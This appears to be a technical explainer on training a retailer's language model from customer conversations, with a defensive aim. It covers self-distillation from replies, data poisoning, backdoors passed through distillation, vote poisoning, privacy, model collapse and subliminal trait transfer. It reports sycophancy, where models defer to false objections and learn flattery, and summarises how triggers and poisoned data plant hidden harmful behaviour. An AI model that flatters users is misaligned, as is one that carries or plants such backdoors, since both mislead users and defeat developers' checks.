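Flux-OPD uses Z to set how much weight the lessons get. It starts from a teacher with no lessons in its prompt and moves toward the geometric mean. It moves all the way where the lessons agree and only part of the way where they conflict. In its simplest setting, the fraction of the way it moves is Z, which is 47% here.

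On a task of writing prompts for video generators, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 78.7 before training. It reached 78.9 by learning from a larger teacher without lessons, 78.6 with OPCD, and 79.3 with Flux-OPD. When Wang and colleagues adapted the experiential-learning cycle to refresh the lessons during a single run, the score fell to 77.1, and the loss jumped each time the lessons changed. The gain from Flux-OPD is small, but the method suits a company whose customers disagree because it keeps the default where there is no consensus, though it doesn't determine which group of customers is right about the refund.

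### Does the reply make the model a better judge?

All of these methods assume that the model makes better choices once it has seen the reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues say this is often true, but they don't measure it directly on their conversations. In the programming experiment, which does measure the effect, Qwen3-8B solved 32.5% of the problems with an error message in its prompt, compared with 27.9% without one. That is a modest improvement from accurate, specific feedback.

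Customers' complaints are often vaguer. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' repair experiment, telling the model only that something was wrong helped much less than explaining how to fix it. In the chat method, the teacher's prompt also lacks the answer that the customer was replying to. If the reply is just "That's wrong", the teacher has to infer which answer the customer means. It may treat its own most likely answer as the wrong one and so avoid "store", but the reply doesn't indicate what to write instead. Adding the original answer to the prompt would show which answer the customer means, but in the programming experiment it biased the teacher too strongly towards the failed attempt.

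Small models make weaker teachers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that its method clearly beat GRPO with Qwen3-8B, was slightly better with Qwen3-0.6B, and did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's scores helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Ye and colleagues found that putting Qwen3-8B's lessons directly into smaller models' prompts could make those models perform worse. Qwen3-8B was a useful teacher for them when it had the same lessons in its own prompt.

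A frozen teacher is the safer choice for a first attempt. OPCD reached 53.9% on Sokoban with a frozen teacher, but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed at every step along with the student's. The programming method likewise fell from 48.8% to 36.1%, though it did slightly better with a teacher that followed the student slowly than with a frozen one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* shows that a self-distillation step with reverse KL can fail to improve the student even when the teacher earns a higher reward. Similarly, in the first section's refund example, a small reverse-KL step at first raised the probability of "anything else". The paper instead uses a forward loss to train the student toward the teacher's probabilities, which is consistent with the results on learning facts from documents.

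The retailer can test the assumption before training. It could take 100 complaints where the refund records show the correct answer to the customer's original question, and ask the assistant each question again with the complaint in its prompt. It would then count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.

### Mistaken, flattering and irrelevant replies

Suppose the assistant has learned the rule and gives "regional" a probability of 0.90. A customer who wants the money today replies, "No, the store manager can sign it." If the model with this message in its prompt gives "regional" only 0.30, the score for the correct word is ln(0.30 / 0.90), or −1.10, and training makes that word less likely for every later customer. Deferring to a mistaken customer in a conversation misleads only that person, but training on the reply can teach the model the mistake, so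 that later customers get the wrong answer without having pressed for it.

Changes of subject do less harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined 24 conversations, half of them with unrelated replies. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the scores of the email's words stayed near zero, whereas a follow-up asking for a more formal tone led to strong penalties for "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". Some unrelated replies produced slightly positive scores, as though changing the subject were mild approval. These were selected examples, and the smaller gains from unfiltered conversations suggest that irrelevant messages still weaken the training. The method learns nothing from a customer who leaves without replying, including one who believes the wrong answer and goes to the store.

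Praise is harder to assess. The paper gives a mathematical argument that the method raises the user's own hidden reward, meaning how much the user values an answer. The argument assumes that the model treats the reply as evidence in the manner of Bayes' rule, so that the score of a whole answer becomes

score = log [chance of this reply after this answer ÷ chance of this reply in general]

Taken literally, the formula fails for complaints. Users are more likely to reply "That's wrong" to a wrong answer, so the formula would make wrong answers more likely. Real models usually shift away from wrong answers instead, because they are instructed to use the message as guidance. The formula fits approval better, which is worrying because if users are more likely to give warm thanks after a flattering answer, those thanks will make flattery more likely. Even where the argument holds, it shows only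 that the model will move toward what the user wants, which in the GPT-4o case included being flattered.

The method removes one cause of sycophancy because it has no separate reward model whose errors the student can exploit. The score also falls to zero once the student matches the teacher, whereas a reward for hearts keeps favouring whatever earns more of them. With a frozen teacher, this limits how far one round of training can move the student. But if each round uses the latest model as the teacher, small shifts toward agreement can add up.

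None of the chat experiments tested whether trained models accept false objections. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but that test doesn't include objections from users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish good feedback from bad, and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets the reply. For the retailer, the most useful addition to the prompt is the memo. A teacher that has both the memo and the customer's objection can identify the objection as false, and its probability for "regional" should stay close to 0.90.

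The retailer could easily check this without changing any weights. It could take questions the assistant answers correctly, add an invented objection to each, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls with and without the memo in the prompt. If it falls sharply even with the memo, a person should review customers' objections before the retailer trains on them.

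## Poisoned data, private data and recycled model output

A customer who insists that the store manager can approve the refund is usually mistaken, but someone could also plant that claim on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Training on the claim affects the model in the same way whether it was planted or an honest mistake.

### Planted documents

Many poisoning attacks try to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

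*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested write gibberish after a trigger. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A hundred documents weren't enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make attacks on large models impractical.

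Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of planted examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold, because gibberish is easy to teach and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, though in a separate experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The more useful finding for a company is that diluting the poisoned documents with clean data offers little protection.

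The rewriting methods described earlier could worsen poisoning by turning one planted document into many. Paraphrasing might remove a trigger phrase, but it would preserve a false fact, such as a forged memo's claim that store managers can approve refunds of up to 5,000 euros.

SFT is the method most directly exposed to poisoning, because it trains the model to copy the planted text. RL with a planted answer key is harder to exploit, because the model must sometimes give the planted wrong answer before training can reward it. In context distillation, the planted document goes into the teacher's prompt, so the teacher may follow any instructions in it that are addressed to a language model and pass the resulting behaviour to the student.

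### A tampered teacher

The teacher is a second weak point in distillation. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, built a backdoor into a 3-billion-parameter Llama model so that it gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger. They then used this model to teach a clean copy, with the trigger in 2% of the student's training prompts.

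| How the student learned | Harmful answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's text, SFT | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's text, reverse KL | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Results for on-policy distillation varied by about nine points between runs, much less than its lead over the other methods. Removing harmful answers from the student's text before the teacher scored it didn't stop the backdoor from transferring, because the teacher's probabilities carry it even when the text is harmless. This is a serious drawback, since the method's main attraction is that the teacher scores every token.

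The attacker in this experiment also needs some influence over the prompts. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a simple rare trigger doesn't pass to a student whose training prompts never include it. To test whether a student gets its backdoor from the teacher or from the data, the researchers trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of them poisoned, with and without a backdoored teacher. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without the backdoored teacher. The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed that teacher to learn it. Replacing a suspect teacher is therefore not enough if the poisoned examples stay in the data.

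### Planted votes

An attacker may not need access to documents or models. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The model has to produce the false statement, and the attacker then votes for it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them malicious.

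In multiple-choice tests, the model's preference for false claims about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%, and its preference for false financial news rose from 34% to 81%. With only 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate for financial news was still 73%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

The effect was much weaker on open questions. When the researchers asked what the invented animal was without offering choices, the model went back to its original answer. Even with 5,000 malicious votes in a set of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false in a preliminary run. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open answers after the standard 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes more easily strengthen something the model can already do than teach it something new, which fits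 the earlier evidence on RL and missing facts. The paper describes the DPO results as comparable, but they are far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

One user's votes can shift a model, but there is little evidence that they can plant a new fact in everyone's answers. The refund question is closer to the insecure code example, because the assistant can already produce the answer "store manager". SFT on accepted answers would copy the planted answer directly. With self-distillation from replies, a false correction in the customer's next message is enough, even without a vote.

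The limit on examples per customer suggested earlier would also help here, and the retailer can ignore votes on answers whose wording the user dictated in the prompt. An attacker can get around the limit by opening many accounts, so the retailer should also check claims about company rules against the memo before training.

### Memorised personal details

Genuine conversations can expose private data. A customer who asks about a refund may give her name, address and order number, and a model trained on the conversation may memorise these details well enough to reproduce them word for word. Recovering such text by prompting the model is called extraction. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than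 10,000 from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely. Running several passes of SFT over raw logs is therefore risky, and training on thousands of rewrites of one customer's complaint would be worse. RL is less likely to teach a phone number, because the model would have to guess the number before it could be rewarded for it. However, a reward model trained on the same logs can memorise them.

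Self-distillation probably falls in between. With forward KL it can pick up a short name quickly, but it has trouble with long random strings, like the invented codes in the earlier experiments. That weakness is useful for privacy, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

### Deletion, filtering and noise

If the customer later asks the retailer to delete her conversation, removing it from the log doesn't change the model. Training on the conversation slightly changed a very large number of weights, and every later update started from those changed weights. The only certain remedy is to go back to a version from before the conversation was used and retrain without it.

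Researchers have tried to avoid that expense with "unlearning", which trains the model to stop producing particular text but may only hide the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run.

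Personal details are much easier to remove before training than after. Software can easily replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders, but it will miss indirect descriptions such as "the only dentist in our village". Aggressive filtering also removes information the assistant needs, such as the name of the office that handles refunds.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For any set S of possible trained models, the training procedure must satisfy

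P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

A small ε means that anyone who examines the model can learn little about whether a given record was in the training data. The term δ allows a very small chance that this guarantee fails. The training program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so no single example can have much effect on the model.

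The noise also makes learning harder. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way with ε of at most 2, and described it as about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Its guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Leaving δ aside, the factor for k records grows to e^(kε), so a customer with 50 conversations would get much weaker protection, and differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee against 250 planted documents.

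The method also works against the purpose of document training, because the noise conceals the influence of a memo that appears only once. The retailer would do better to train on the memo normally and use the strict treatment only for conversations.

Another option is to train the model on the user's own device, so that conversations don't have to leave it. Kongsilp chose very small models partly because they can be trained this way overnight on a phone. The private details still enter that phone's copy of the model, and other users don't benefit from what it learns.

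### Permission to train on conversations

The main providers treat consumer and business data differently. Anthropic can train on consumer chats under the three conditions described in the first section. Under a change announced in August 2025, it keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off, and Google's Gemini app had a similar setting. All three companies excluded business customers' data from training by default, although Google could use prompts sent through the free tier of its developer service.

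Companies revise these terms often, so the date of each conversation matters as well as the current wording. Withdrawing permission usually stops only future training. The retailer also needs its own permission from customers, since a provider's promise not to use their data doesn't give the retailer the right to use it.

### When a model trains on its own output

Each month, the retailer's logs contain more text written by its own assistant, and training on that text can make later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got worse from one generation to the next. In this effect, which they named model collapse, rare content disappears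 first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Recycling model output can eliminate a rare topic by chance alone. Suppose one customer question in a thousand concerns exchanges without a receipt, and the assistant generates 1,000 practice conversations. The probability that none of them covers this question is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the next model learns only from those conversations, the topic is permanently lost.

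When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. Small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good as before or improved slightly when it was added.

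Their mathematical explanation uses simple linear models. If e is the error that one round of fitting adds, then after n rounds

replacing the data: error = e × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = n × e

accumulating the data: error ≤ e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65 × e

In round i, the new synthetic data are only 1/i of the total, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². After ten rounds, replacing the data each time gives an error of 10e, while accumulating them gives at most 1.55e. In image models, accumulation only slowed the decline and didn't stop it.

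The urgency of the problem depends on how collapse is defined. *Position* (2025) argues that total collapse is virtually no threat at present. In its simplest model, with D examples and N equally common kinds of content, total collapse takes about D × ln N generations. With 10,000 conversations and 1,000 kinds of question, that is 69,000 generations, or more than 5,000 years of monthly updates. But rare questions would disappear far sooner, and those are often the ones customers most need help with.

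*Context Collapse* (2026) gives a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked a different question, whether errors grow without limit over generations, so the two results don't conflict. Their question is more relevant to a retailer with a fixed set of documents.

Most of the methods in earlier sections bring in something from outside the model, which makes them safer than the loop Shumailov and colleagues studied. Rewriting uses a real document, as long as the generator works from the original each time and not from earlier rewrites. RL trains on the model's own text but adds an outside score. On-policy distillation uses a teacher, which serves as an outside reference as long as it stays fixed. SFT on the assistant's own past answers is the closest to Shumailov and colleagues' loop.

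Training works better when the answers are checked first. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than the unverified whole, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds newly verified examples to all the earlier ones and retrains from the same base model instead of continuing from the latest version. This takes more computation every time, but it also lets the retailer drop a poisoned document or a deleted conversation before the next run, so that no trace of it carries over in the weights.

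These remedies have limits outside the company's own system. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that they assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the text, or has correct labels. The retailer knows which answers its assistant wrote, but not which complaints customers wrote with a chatbot.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Recycled text can also carry information that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that might refer to owls. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the numbers, also began to prefer owls. The effect was reliable only when the two models shared the same base model.

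*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, which slightly changes every word or number it produces. A student with the same internal structure can best predict those outputs by learning the same shift. Instructions that didn't produce such a constant shift didn't transfer.

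A shared base model now seems to help transfer but not to be required for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size and design. Transfer was usually much weaker when students trained on numbers from a different model. With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences. They also produced transfer with full fine-tuning and a simple optimiser, which counts against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

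Worse traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice on narrow topics, then used it to teach a copy without that training on ordinary prompts. The table shows how often each model gave coherent but harmful answers afterwards.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Mathematics prompts |
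|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Forward KL on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teacher's own rate was 83.3%. In a related test, removing harmful answers from the student's text made no difference to on-policy distillation, which was also true for the backdoors. The choice of prompts did matter, since much less of the harmful behaviour transferred with mathematics prompts.

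Self-distillation fully meets the shared-base condition, and Blank and colleagues' prompted teacher is a self-distillation teacher. The risk is smaller than this suggests because the teacher has had no separate training, so only its prompt can introduce a new trait. A refund rule changes a few particular words and is unlikely to affect answers about other subjects, but a memo that describes customers as cheats might affect the assistant's tone everywhere. The retailer should therefore give the teacher the rule in neutral language, without the surrounding commentary, and treat angry customer replies with the same caution.

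The effect can also be useful. Askin and colleagues distilled a well-behaved teacher into student models that already gave harmful advice, using prompts unrelated to safety. Harmful answers fell almost to the original level. This supports using the original model to restore a fine-tuned one, provided the original was sound.

### Checks that can stop a bad update

Souly and colleagues note that a defender has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The table below lists five checks and what each would miss.

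| Check | Planted data | Private data | Recycled output and hidden traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | a forgery in a trusted source | personal details in permitted text | chatbot text that a customer sent as their own |
| Holding data back | an attack nobody notices in time | details nobody asks to remove | traits already in the teacher |
| Regression tests | triggers the tests don't contain | text the tests don't try to extract | rare questions and unsuspected traits |
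| Staged release | triggers only the attacker uses | leaks that users don't recognise | slow decline |
| Rollback | a backdoor in the older version too | text someone has already extracted | faults that built up over many versions |

A provenance record lists the source, date and permission for each training example, the model that wrote it, and the training updates that used it. If the retailer discovers a forged memo, it can use these records to find every passage generated from the memo. Without them, the other checks can detect a problem but can't identify what to remove.

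Holding new data back for a few weeks gives employees time to correct a memo and customers time to withdraw permission. It also allows time for refunds to appear in the records after the conversations they relate to. The delay makes the data less current, which matters more for live RL than for an occasional round of SFT. Some original data should stay out of training permanently, to serve as a test.

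Regression tests compare the new version with an older one on the same questions. In Kongsilp's simulation, the daily test was enough to reveal a sudden collapse, but a slow decline is harder to detect. The agents that judged their own work for a year lost only about 0.13 points a day on average after their peak, so a comparison with the previous day would rarely have revealed the decline. The retailer should also compare every version with a fixed older one.

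Tests also have to cover the complete update. OpenAI found that each change in its sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. For backdoors, Sumit and colleagues recommend giving teacher and student the same inputs, trying possible triggers in several positions, and training a comparison student without the teacher. These checks help only if the auditor has some idea what the trigger might be. Hidden traits present the same difficulty. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that a developer who suspects a trait usually doesn't know which one to test for, and proposes a way to search without naming it. The method in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) can suppress a trait during training, but it has to monitor the direction that corresponds to that trait.

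A staged release gives the new version to a small group of users first. This works well for catching common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. A backdoor may not appear until the attacker uses it.

Rollback limits the damage when other defenses fail. It is easiest when each update is a separate LoRA adapter, because the retailer can load the previous one. But when a customer's conversation must be deleted, the retailer must also retire every saved version trained on it, and may have to retrain a version without it to have a safe one to roll back to.
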